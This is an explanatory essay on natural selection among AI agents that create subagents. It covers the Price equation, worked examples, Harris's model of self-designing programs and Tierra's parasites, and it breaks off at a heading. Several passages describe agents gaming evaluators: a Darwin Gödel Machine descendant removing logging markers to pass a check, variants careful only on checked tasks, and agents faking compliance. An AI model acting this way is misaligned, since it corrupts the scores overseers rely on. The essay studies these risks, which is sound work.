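# Selection pressures in populations of agents that create other agents

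## What it takes for selection to act on agents that create agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with tools and instructions, that pursues a task over many steps. Some agents create other agents, called subagents, to do part of the work. An agent that creates subagents, assigns them work and combines their results is an orchestrator. Since 1990, researchers have observed natural selection in populations of short computer programs that copy themselves, often with results that nobody designed. Agents that create agents might evolve this way too, depending on what passes from parent to offspring and what happens to it afterwards. One can check both for any given system.

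Suppose a software company leaves an orchestrator to fix bugs overnight. The orchestrator starts with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads first) and a file of working notes about the company's code. For each bug, it creates a subagent and gives it a copy of both. A subagent with a hard bug may create its own subagents and pass the prompt and notes to them. By morning, several hundred agents have run and finished, all descended from the orchestrator. They form a family tree, which can grow for a long time without the population evolving.

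### The three conditions

The usual test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproductive success), and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). The population changes as long as all three hold.

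These principles don't require genes. Lewontin points out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture, so inheritance through a text file should also work. Individuals don't have to compete for scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection can even act on free molecules. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube. When the researchers added a substance that hinders the copying, a mutant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment. It is the number of working descendants the variant leaves in that environment, regardless of what its designer intended.

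Later writers have corrected the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that a trait can evolve even when fitness is not heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring this generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on reproduction after that. Offspring also need only resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. Two of Godfrey-Smith's remarks matter a lot for AI. Variation need not be random, so the deliberate edits that a language model makes to its notes count as variation, and selection by human breeders meets the same conditions as selection in the wild.

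Selection can also favor agents that reproduce faster without having more offspring each. Godfrey-Smith compares two types of organism in which every individual splits into two, one type every day and the other every second day. After ten days, a founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and a founder of the slow type has 32. An agent variant that finishes and restarts sooner would have the same kind of advantage, even if it were no better at the job.

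These conditions do not guarantee that a population will change. Godfrey-Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which a trait varies, raises fitness and is strongly heritable, but the population stays the same. Offspring tend to fall slightly below their parents on the trait, which cancels the advantage. Something similar could happen in the bug-fixing tree if every agent shortens the notes before passing them on, since the shortening may cancel the advantage of long, detailed notes.

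### Why a tree of identical subagents does not evolve

Most subagents today are disposable. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent works on a task in its own context window (the text that the model can take in at once) and returns only the result, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent normally receives only the task prompt from its parent, not the parent's conversation. The exception is a "fork", which carries the conversation over.

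Suppose every agent in the bug-fixing tree receives the same system prompt and the same notes. If each one creates ten subagents, the sixth generation has a million members, all with identical inherited material. Because there is only one variant, its share of the population stays at 100 percent however large the tree grows.

The agents will still behave differently, because language models generate text partly at random and the bugs differ too. Some subagents will succeed and others will fail. But none of these differences are passed on to other agents, so inheritance is missing. It is still missing if the orchestrator tailors each subagent to its job. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026), a test of how well models act as orchestrators, describes each new subagent by four settings: its role, the model that runs it, its tools and its local context. An orchestrator that chooses these afresh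 every time produces plenty of variation, but if it discards the settings once the subagent has reported, no later agent inherits them.

Stopping the weaker subagents halfway through is not enough either. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling. One type dies faster than another, so the mix changes, but neither type reproduces. He treats culling as only one part of evolution by natural selection.

All three conditions hold if the subagents can edit their copies of the notes, and the orchestrator keeps the notes of those whose fixes pass the tests and hands copies to the next night's subagents. For example, one notes file in a hundred might contain a new line, and files with the line might leave 20 percent more copies each night than files without it. The ratio of files with the line to files without it would then start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.2 a night. The line would be in half the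 files after about 25 nights and in 99 percent of them after about 50. The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for the extra copies, whether the line leads to better fixes or to fixes that pass the tests without curing the bug.

Selection needs rival versions to act on, and editing alone doesn't create them. If the company keeps a single notes file and an agent rewrites it every evening, the file may improve, but there are no other versions for it to compete with. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which matches evolutionary terms to AI systems, uses "Lamarckian" for learned improvements that later models or agents inherit, after the old idea that animals pass on what they acquire during life, and "Darwinian" for selection among existing variants. A system can have Lamarckian inheritance without Darwinian selection. The overnight orchestrator has both, because its subagents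 write the improvements and their success determines which ones spread.

### What agents can inherit

Several recent systems already keep material that later agents can inherit. Most of it is in the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a growing body of work that revises prompts, memories, skills and workflows based on how earlier runs went. It also criticizes this work for usually seeking the next good configuration for the current task, with no general rule for what to retain. This gap matters for evolution because a rule for what to retain is a large part of the selection pressure.

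*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness that stores four kinds of entry: prompt notes with instructions on how to behave, memories with facts, skills with procedures the agent can run, and subagent specifications with reusable roles. The agent can request a change to these entries, or a separate call to a model can review what happened and propose one. The harness applies the edit between turns, records its trigger and purpose, and keeps earlier versions so that someone can undo it. The base prompt and the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds, stay fixed.

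An entry can found a lineage, meaning an agent together with its descendants, only if it lasts long enough. In *Prime Agent*, a local entry belongs to one session, and only entries that someone has explicitly asked to make global remain available to later sessions. A useful trick in a local note is therefore lost when the session ends, however well it worked.

Claude Code offers something more permanent, the agent template. This is a text file with a name, a description, a list of tools, a choice of model and a system prompt. According to Anthropic's instructions, the user can write the file or ask Claude to write it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends making one when you keep creating the same kind of worker with the same instructions. A user who follows that advice is already selecting in a small way, because they save some kinds of worker and not others.

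Gao and colleagues' method, SwarmExp, extracts skills, tricks and descriptions of the available models from the records of past runs and puts them into the orchestrator's context for later runs. This improved results on several kinds of task. All that remains of the subagents is the extracted information in the orchestrator's context, which shapes the subagents it creates later.

Agents can also inherit traits through the model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, include adapters in what can be inherited. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that people attach to an existing model. They count fine-tuning (further training) and merging (combining the weights of several models) among the sources of variation. *Prime Agent* mentions a slower route, in which records of what agents did become training data for later models.

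| Inherited material | How variants arise | Who or what decides on further copies |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | The orchestrator writes one for each subagent | Usually nobody; the prompt goes when the subagent does |
| Notes and memories | Agents add, change and delete entries as they work | Whoever makes an entry global or rolls it back |
| Skill files | Agents turn procedures that worked into reusable files | The agents or programs that load them in later runs |
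| Agent template | A user or a model writes or edits the file | The user who keeps it and the orchestrator that calls it |
| Harness code | A model proposes edits | Often an automatic score on a set of tasks |
| Weights and adapters | Developers train, fine-tune and merge | Developers, and customers who choose among models |

The right-hand column matters most. Rana and Singh list rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market performance, survival and evasion as possible sources of selection, and some of these have little to do with whether an agent did its job. They propose asking of any system, "Can this system become a lineage?" A tree of disposable subagents cannot, though it probably could if it had a shared, editable store of skills. The two systems can look identical to a user.

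### What is it that evolves?

Lewontin's principles apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, and several things in an agent system might qualify at once. Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which makes copies of itself, from the interactor, which meets the environment as a whole and succeeds or fails there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* surveys this literature. In the bug-fixing tree, the running subagent is the interactor, since it passes or fails the tests, and text is what gets carried forward.

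The smallest plausible unit of selection is a prompt, or even one line of an agent's notes. A line can be copied from one notes file to another and spread among agents that have little else in common. An agent template is a larger unit, because its prompt, tools and choice of model are copied together and succeed or fail together. A model lineage is larger still, and consists of a model, the versions that developers derive from it, and the versions derived from those.

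These units can be separated, and they can fare differently. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) took a harness that an automatic process had improved while it ran on Anthropic's Opus model and ran it on Google's Gemini instead. It initially scored 68.41 there, below the 73.89 of the plain harness the process had started from. So a harness's fitness depends on the model it runs on, much as Spiegelman's mutant RNA had an advantage only when the inhibitor was present.

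Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin gives the case of a mutant form of the fungus *Aspergillus*. Inside a mixed cell, the mutant particles crowd out the normal ones, but a fungus with only mutant particles dies. Selection among whole fungi therefore works against the mutant particles, and the mixture persists. Similarly, a line in a shared notes file might lead agents to copy it everywhere while making each of them slightly worse at fixing bugs. The line would become more common relative to other lines, even as the templates that carry it became less common relative to other templates. Anyone who reports that a variant is "fitter" has to say which copies they counted, and over what period. In Harris's (2026) model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, long-run success depends on how well a program's successors design their own successors,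 so a program that does very well today can still found a lineage that dies out.

### Training one model and selecting among many

In gradient descent, the standard method of training a model, a program repeatedly measures a single network's error and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce that error. This differs from selection because the network does not reproduce or compete with other networks. People still often say that training "selects" for a behaviour, which is harmless for some purposes.

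*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training in evolutionary terms, with the large, randomly initialised network as a pool of variation and gradient descent as the selective pressure. But it stresses that this pressure falls on the whole network uniformly, and that the network cannot generate fresh variation in one place without disturbing what it has already learned. A population can do this easily, since one member can try something new while the others stay as they are.

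In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) formally separates training from selection among models. He first works out which distinctions about the world a model must preserve to predict its training text as well as possible. Because this result covers only one model and one fixed body of text, he has to add explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection among lineages to analyze competition between models.

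In practice, developers use both gradient descent and selection. A company that trains six candidate models, releases the best one and builds its next model from that release is using gradient descent to change each candidate and selection to choose among them. The same is true of orchestrators trained to create subagents. Training changes one model, and selection begins when several such models compete to be the basis of the next.

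### Breeder and ecosystem settings

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes two settings by who or what controls selection. In a breeder setting, people set the criteria and control reproduction, as a horse breeder does. In an ecosystem setting, variants copy themselves and the environment determines which of them persist. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly distinguishes domestication from blind evolution, though he and Müller's group disagree about how close AI is to blind evolution.

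Researchers have long evolved programs both with and without an explicit scoring rule. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that an engineer who wants a walking robot usually writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, such as by how far it walks before falling. The algorithm then breeds new candidates from the high scorers. Other researchers write no such formula and let programs compete for processor time and storage, so the programs that manage to reproduce remain in the population.

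Harris's model makes the breeder setting exact. Let $y_m(t)$ be the amount of program $m$ at step $t$, let $f_m$ be the computing power that people allocate to its descendants, and let $Q_{nm}$ be the probability that $m$, when it designs a successor, designs program $n$. Then

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t).$$

People choose $f$ but not $Q$, which follows from what the programs do when they run. A breeder of self-designing programs therefore decides which lineages grow but not what the next generation looks like. In an ecosystem setting, nobody chooses $f$ either.

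Many agent systems fall somewhere between a breeder setting and an ecosystem. The overnight orchestrator picks which notes to copy, but people wrote its instructions and can change them, so this is still a breeder setting in which people control selection indirectly. If the subagents instead published their skill files on the open internet, where other companies' agents downloaded whatever looked useful, no one could change the selection criterion, and the setting would be much closer to an ecosystem. Human control also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, which leaves little chance of catching rare catastrophic failures.

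### Tierra and Avida

Most of the detailed evidence on programs that reproduce comes from two platforms for digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer and compete for processor time and memory.

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a small-scale example of an ecosystem setting. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) treats the program as the genome, processor time as energy and memory as space. A run starts with one hand-written organism of 80 instructions in a memory, called the "soup", that holds 60,000 instructions. This ancestor finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, requests a free block of memory of that size, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and then divides. The offspring gets its own simulated processor and does the same. Ray gave the ancestor no ability except self-copying, and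 no formula scores the organisms.

Two parts of the operating system act as the environment. The "slicer" gives each organism a short turn on the processor. Its settings can favour large organisms, small ones or neither, so the designer still influences which organisms succeed. The "reaper" removes organisms once the memory is about 80 percent full. Newborns join the bottom of a queue and the reaper takes organisms from the top, so old organisms die eventually. An organism moves up the queue when it executes an instruction that causes an error, so faulty programs tend to die early. The first organisms fill the memory with about 375 individuals, after which a typical organism reproduces only once before it dies.

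Copying errors serve as mutations. Ray usually set the rate at one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which leaves roughly 92 to 97 percent of an 80-instruction program's offspring as exact copies. Tierra also flips bits in the soup at a lower background rate and occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrongly. Ray writes that without any mutation at the start there would be no evolution, as with the identical subagents. Almost any change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language of only 32 instructions that tolerates changes better. Prompts are more tolerant still, since an agent with one altered sentence in its instructions will usually run. An organism in Tierra cannot write over another's memory, but it can read and execute the code there. This made parasites possible, which are programs that reproduce by using another program's code.

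Avida followed in 1993, when Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built it at the California Institute of Technology. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works. As in Tierra, each organism copies its genome instruction by instruction, with errors at a rate that the experimenter sets. The main addition is a reward for computing logic functions. Organisms receive binary numbers from the environment, and an organism that outputs the correct result of a specified function gets extra processor time, which lets it copy itself faster. The instruction set contains one logical operation, NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. An organism can build every other logic function from it. For example, feeding the same number in twice gives NOT, and applying NOT to the output of NAND gives AND. Avida falls between the two settings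 because researchers choose which functions to reward and by how much, but they do not pick the parents. A function that takes more processor time than it gains slows the organism's copying.

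## How to calculate when selection works against the designer's goal

Lewontin's conditions determine whether a population can evolve, but not in which direction. To work that out, biologists use an equation that the American geneticist George Price published in 1970. For any measurable trait, it splits the change in the trait's average over one generation into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance. If the trait is something the designer wants, such as the share of tasks that an agent does carefully, the equation shows when the population gets worse.

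### The Price equation

Suppose variant $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of a population of agents, and each agent of that variant has the trait value $z_i$ and leaves $w_i$ copies per round. The average trait value is $\bar z = \sum_i q_i z_i$ and the average number of copies per agent is $\bar w = \sum_i q_i w_i$.

After one round of copying, the share of variant $i$ is

$$q_i' = q_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}.$$

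The ratio $w_i/\bar w$ is the variant's relative fitness. Variants with a relative fitness above 1 gain share and the others lose it.

The copies may also differ from their parents. If copies of variant $i$ differ by $\Delta z_i$ on average, the new average of the trait is $\sum_i q_i'(z_i + \Delta z_i)$. Subtracting the old average gives

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w} - 1\right) z_i + \sum_i q_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,\Delta z_i .$$

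Relative fitness always averages 1, so the first sum is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The second sum is the average change between parent and offspring, in which parents with more offspring count for more. This is the Price equation:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{w}{\bar w}, z\right) + \mathrm{E}\left(\frac{w}{\bar w}\,\Delta z\right).$$

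The second term weights each change between parent and offspring by how much the parent reproduces. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals who would pass on a badly distorted trait but don't reproduce, so the distortion adds nothing to the total. In the same way, an agent that improves its notes before handing them on helps the population only to the extent that other agents receive those notes.

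Let $z$ be a trait the designer values. Its average falls when agents with less of it tend to leave more copies, which makes the covariance negative, and changes during copying, which the second term measures, are too small to make up the loss. This can happen even if the agents have no goals of their own. The agents must differ in $z$, because otherwise the covariance is zero, and their copies must inherit those differences. If agents differed in carefulness only by chance, careless agents might still leave more copies, but those copies would be as careful on average as anyone else's, so the second term would exactly cancel the first.

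### A worked example

Suppose 90 percent of the agents in the bug-fixing company carry notes file A. They do 95 percent of their tasks carefully and leave 1.0 copies each per round. The other 10 percent carry notes file B. They do 60 percent of their tasks carefully and leave 1.3 copies each per round, perhaps because careless work takes less time. All copies are exact, so the second term of the equation is zero.

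The average number of copies is $0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 1.3 = 1.03$. After one round, B's share is $0.13/1.03$, or 12.6 percent, and the average share of careful work has fallen from 0.915 to about 0.906. The covariance gives the same answer. With two variants it is the product of their shares, the difference in fitness and the difference in the trait, divided by average fitness:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 \times (-0.35)}{1.03} \approx -0.009.$$

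| Round | Share of agents with B | Average share of careful work | Average copies per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.915 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.906 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.848 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.738 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.616 | 1.29 |

No agent changes its behaviour at any point. An auditor who compared each agent with its parent would find nothing wrong. To see the problem, the auditor would have to count the variants. The decline also starts slowly, at less than one percentage point in the first round, and is about 2.3 points a round when the two variants are equally common.

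The last column follows from Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself and copying is exact, the covariance becomes a variance:

$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}.$$

Variance cannot be negative, so average fitness rises until only the fittest variants are left. The company's agents would multiply faster every round while their work got worse.

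One remedy is to overwrite some of B's copies with A's notes each round. If the company overwrites more than 23 percent, B dies out, because each B agent then leaves fewer than $1.3 \times 0.77 \approx 1.0$ copies that are still B. Overwriting only 10 percent still limits B to about 57 percent of the population, and careful work settles at about 0.75. At that point the two terms of the Price equation cancel. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the more familiar version of this balance, in which selection improves a trait and faulty transmission degrades it.

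The company could instead change which agents get copied. Suppose a reviewer gives a bonus of $b$ extra copies to every agent that looks careful, and judges correctly 80 percent of the time. A then leaves $1.0 + 0.8b$ copies and B leaves $1.3 + 0.2b$, so $b$ must exceed 0.5 for A to have the advantage. If the reviewer is right only 60 percent of the time, $b$ must exceed 1.5, and if the reviewer is guessing, no bonus is large enough.

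*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI lineages that give up some copies in order to help humans. Selection favours helping fully if the reward, multiplied by how much more likely helpful agents are to receive it, makes up for the copies given up. If humans support helpful and unhelpful lineages alike, selection never favours helping. This holds even when the help makes humans better able to support AI systems, because every lineage shares that benefit.

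The Price equation tracks only averages, so one cannot apply it repeatedly to predict later generations, as *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out. Predicting them requires the full distribution of variants. The 20-round forecast above works only because there are two variants with known shares and fixed fitness. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, suggests that the equation is useful mainly as a general theory of selection and less as a way to predict evolution.

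### Traits that change together

A company might never reward carelessness and still get more of it, if carelessness goes along with something that it does reward. For two traits, the standard formula is Lande's equation, after the biologist Russell Lande:

$$\Delta \bar z_1 = G_{11}\beta_1 + G_{12}\beta_2 .$$

Here $G_{11}$ is the inherited variance of trait 1 and $G_{12}$ is the inherited covariance between the two traits. Each $\beta$ is a selection gradient, roughly the proportional gain in fitness from one more unit of that trait while the other stays fixed. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* also separates the direct response to selection (the first term) from the indirect response (the second).

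For example, let trait 1 be the share of careful work, with an inherited standard deviation of 0.1, and trait 2 be speed, with a standard deviation of 2 tasks an hour. If faster agents tend to be less careful, with a correlation of −0.5, then $G_{12} = -0.5 \times 0.1 \times 2 = -0.1$. Suppose each extra task per hour brings 5 percent more copies and care has no effect on copying. Speed then rises by 0.2 tasks an hour each round, and careful work falls by half a percentage point. To hold care steady, the company would have to give 5 percent more copies for every ten points of extra care. Speed would then rise by 0.15 tasks an hour each round, a quarter less than before.

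Animal breeders know this effect well. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, cite this example and look for the same effect in reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's good answers and makes them more likely. The population is all the answers one model might give, and an answer's "fitness" is the factor by which a training step changes its probability. The Price equation still holds even though no agents reproduce, because its derivation requires only that each answer's share of the population can change.

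Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. Each question had four options, so following suggestions that were right 25 percent of the time earned no more than guessing. The covariance, summed over the training steps, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Populations of agents can behave similarly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a price on one trait shifted another trait that had no price.

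### When chance outweighs selection

The Price equation uses the number of copies that each variant actually leaves, which depends partly on chance. Suppose a careless variant makes up 10 percent of a population and leaves 1 percent more copies than its rival. Selection should raise its share by about 0.09 percentage points per round. But if each round's agents are in effect random draws from the previous round's copies, the share also varies randomly with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/N}$ for $N$ agents. That is 3 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.03 points for a million.

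Over many rounds selection keeps pushing the same way, while lucky and unlucky rounds partly cancel. A standard approximation from population genetics combines the two. A variant with a small advantage $s$ and a starting share $p$ eventually takes over with probability

$$\frac{1 - e^{-2Nsp}}{1 - e^{-2Ns}} .$$

With 100 agents, the careless variant takes over about 21 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if it had no advantage. With 10,000 agents, it is almost certain to take over. As a rule of thumb, the outcome depends on selection when $Ns$ is well above 1 and on chance when $Ns$ is well below 1.

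A weak pressure towards careless work might hardly matter in a company with a few dozen agents but decide the outcome in one with a hundred thousand. A strong pressure matters in both. Variant B from the worked example has a 30 percent advantage and would take over a population of 100 more than 99 percent of the time. The relevant population size is the number of agents whose material gets copied. An orchestrator that runs 500 subagents but keeps only five of their notes files each night has a population much closer to five, and it can easily lose a good file by chance.

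### Programs that design their successors

The calculations so far assume a fixed set of variants. Harris asks what happens when each program designs the next one. In biology, mutations are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, whereas a program that designs its successor might produce one very unlike itself. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a tree. One program is at the root, each program branches into the successors it might design, and no branch returns to an earlier design. Fitness is still the computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants.

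Fitness need not rise in this model. The simplest counterexample is a tree with no branches, in which every program designs one successor less fit than itself. There is only one variant at any time, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the change in fitness comes entirely from the second term, which measures the change from parent to offspring. Fisher's theorem doesn't guarantee an increase here, because it assumes exact copying. Even in biology, frequent enough mutations can cancel the gains from selection.

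What counts in the long run is a number that Harris calls the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program $n$ and let $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of its descendants after $s$ generations. The exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

which is the lineage's average growth factor per generation. Suppose program X has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.5. X's lineage is twice as large after one generation. After three, it is still at 2 and Y's is at 2.25. The exponents are 1 and 1.5, so Y's lineage takes over.

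A descendant's exponent can be lower than its parent's but not higher, because the parent's lineage includes everything the descendant will produce. Wherever these limits exist, any branch whose exponent drops below the root's will shrink to a negligible share, however many descendants it has in the meantime.

Developers have met the same problem in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), coding agents rewrite their own code, a benchmark scores each new version, and the system discards versions that can no longer edit code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts how well it can improve itself, and proposes judging the agent by its descendants' combined scores instead. The system in University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) uses this combined score so that it can keep edits whose benefits appear only later. The combined score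 is a rough, finite version of a lineage exponent.

Harris adds a condition called $\eta$-locking to guarantee that fitness reaches its maximum. Every program must have at least some fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further locked copies. If a program's other successors are worse, the locked copies preserve its fitness. Harris proves that if locking holds and reachable fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest level that the tree can reach.

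A weaker condition, that each program has some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself, isn't enough, because average fitness can then go up and down forever. The upper limit is also needed, because without it a new program can have so many successors that they far outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If most of those successors are failures, so is most of the population. This can happen repeatedly while average fitness grows without bound.

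Maximizing fitness helps people only if fitness matches what they want. In the worked example, both variants copy themselves exactly, so they meet the locking condition. Fitness converges to its maximum of 1.3, but careful work falls to 0.60. Harris notes that expected outcomes can be terrible even when almost the whole population has converged, if one badly misaligned program is enough to cause a catastrophe.

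Harris then considers evaluators that programs can fool. Let a program's fitness be $f = f_C + f_D$, where $f_C$ comes from genuine capability and $f_D$ from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. Suppose a program's skill at one doesn't affect how well it designs successors that are skilled at the other. Fitness is then highest when both terms are at their maximum, so under locking and bounded fitness the population converges to maximum capability and deception. If capability can contribute at most 1.0 and deception at most 0.3, a perfectly capable honest program has a fitness of 1.0 and eventually loses to one that reaches 1.3.

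This result depends largely on the additive form. If evaluators caught most deception and cut off the programs responsible, deception would lower fitness and selection would act against it. The model also leaves out some things real agents can do, such as merging code, communicating with one another and changing strategy in response to what evaluators do.

### When the objective measure is incomplete

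Harris tentatively concludes that it may help to bound fitness and to base reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. He expects programs to exploit such criteria too, but argues that this wouldn't specifically promote deception of human evaluators.

But his proof works for any second source of fitness. If $f_D$ stands for exploiting gaps in an automatic test, the population converges to maximum capability and maximum exploitation. The upper limit on fitness doesn't prevent this. It could help if programs could reach the limit without exploiting the test, since exploitation would then add nothing to their fitness once they got there. But exploitation would still raise the fitness of every program below the limit.

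The damage from an incomplete measure depends on where its gaps are. Suppose the company automatically checks half of all tasks and deducts 2 copies times the fraction of an agent's tasks that it finds to be careless. If the company picks the tasks at random after the agents have finished, it finds careless work in 2.5 percent of A's tasks and 20 percent of B's. A then leaves 0.95 copies and B leaves 0.90, so selection favors the more careful agent even though half of all tasks go unchecked.

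Now suppose the company always checks the same half of the tasks, such as those that come with automated tests. A new variant, C, does 95 percent of the checked tasks carefully and 25 percent of the others. Overall it is as careless as B, but it loses only 0.05 copies and leaves 1.25. C takes over, and the average falls towards 0.60 while the company's own figures stay at 95 percent. The covariance between care and fitness, which was positive with only A and B, is now negative. So a measure that works on the existing population can fail as soon as a person or program writes a new variant. Random checks prevent this, but they don't help with qualities that no automatic check can measure.

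*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* recounts a similar case from *Darwin Gödel Machine*, in which the evaluation looked for hallucinated tool use, where an agent reports using a tool that it didn't use. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the logging markers that the check relied on. The check was automatic, so no human judge had to be persuaded, but anyone who read the score would have believed something false. The distinction between exploiting a test and deceiving people may therefore be less clear than Harris's advice requires.

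Heavier penalties can lead selection to favor agents that fake compliance. In Lo and Zhao's model, an evaluator removes a share of the copies of any agent it judges to be serving itself, and it errs 10 percent of the time. Complying reduces an agent's copies by 10 percent, faking compliance by 15 percent, and escaping the evaluator altogether by 20 percent. Agents that genuinely comply end up with the most copies only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Below that range, agents that ignore the rules do better, and above it, fakers do, because the evaluator sometimes penalizes honest agents by mistake but never penalizes fakers. The assumption that fakers are never penalized is pessimistic, since a real evaluator would catch some of them, which would reduce the advantage of faking.

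Faster search doesn't correct a wrong measure. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models agents that generate variants of themselves and keep whichever scores best. In one simulation, a population that relied on natural selection alone needed about 145 generations to recover 99 percent of the growth it was losing through poor adaptation. When agents also learned and tried one variant each per generation, it needed about six. If the evaluator's target is wrong, the agents approach it at the same long-run rate as they would a correct one, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. The population can still recover if it includes a lineage that behaves correctly and if real outcomes, as well as the evaluator's scores, affect which lineages grow. This correction is slowest when the measure is nearly right, because the correct lineage has only a small advantage.

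## Programs that reproduce by using other programs' code

The calculations so far assumed that a variant's fitness was fixed or came from an evaluator. Tierra, Thomas Ray's system of self-copying programs, has no evaluator, and a program's success soon came to depend on which other programs were nearby. Within the first few million executed instructions, Ray usually found programs that were about half as long as the ancestor and could no longer copy themselves, but were still multiplying.

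### How a parasite copies itself

A jump instruction in Tierra specifies its destination by a pattern, rather than by a numerical address as in most machine code. The language has two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1, and programs use short runs of them as labels. A jump followed by 0011 makes the system search outwards for the nearest 1100, the complementary pattern, and continue from there. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions and doesn't stop at the program's own boundary. Because Tierra protects memory only against writing, a processor can run a neighbouring program's code.

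Ray's 80-instruction ancestor has three parts. The first finds the label 1111 at the program's beginning and 1110 at its end, and subtracts the addresses to get the length. The second requests memory for an offspring, calls the copying routine and then divides. The third, the copying routine, starts with the label 1100.

The label in the middle of the program, 1100, differs from the end label, 1110, by one bit. If a copying error flips that bit, the mutant finds an end label in the middle of its program and measures its length as 45 instructions. Its offspring contain the first two parts but no copying routine. They also inherit the false end label, so their own offspring have 45 instructions too.

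At Ray's usual error rates, this bit flips in one of every 5,000 to 12,500 offspring. The ancestor executes 813 instructions for each offspring after its first, so the mutation should occur about once every 4 to 10 million instructions. Other mutations can also produce parasites, so this estimate fits Ray's observation that parasites appear within a few million instructions, on a laptop that ran 12 million an hour.

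The 45-instruction program reproduces as follows:

1. It finds its own beginning and end and stores its address and length in its processor's registers, which are small slots for numbers.
2. It requests a free block of 45 instructions.
3. It calls the label 1100. Its own code no longer contains that label, so the search continues into a neighbouring host and finds it there.
4. The parasite's processor runs the host's copying routine. The routine copies whatever the registers point to, which is the parasite.
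5. The routine ends with an instruction to return to the caller. The processor goes back to the parasite's code, which divides and starts on the next offspring.

The host's processor keeps running, so the host loses nothing directly. But hosts and parasites compete for memory, and parasites reproduce faster. The ancestor executes about 10 instructions for each one it copies, so a parasite should need to execute roughly 460 per offspring, compared with the host's 813. The parasite would therefore reproduce about 1.8 times as fast, consistent with the "almost twice as fast" in Ray's *parasites* (1996).

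### Resistant hosts, hyper-parasites and cheaters

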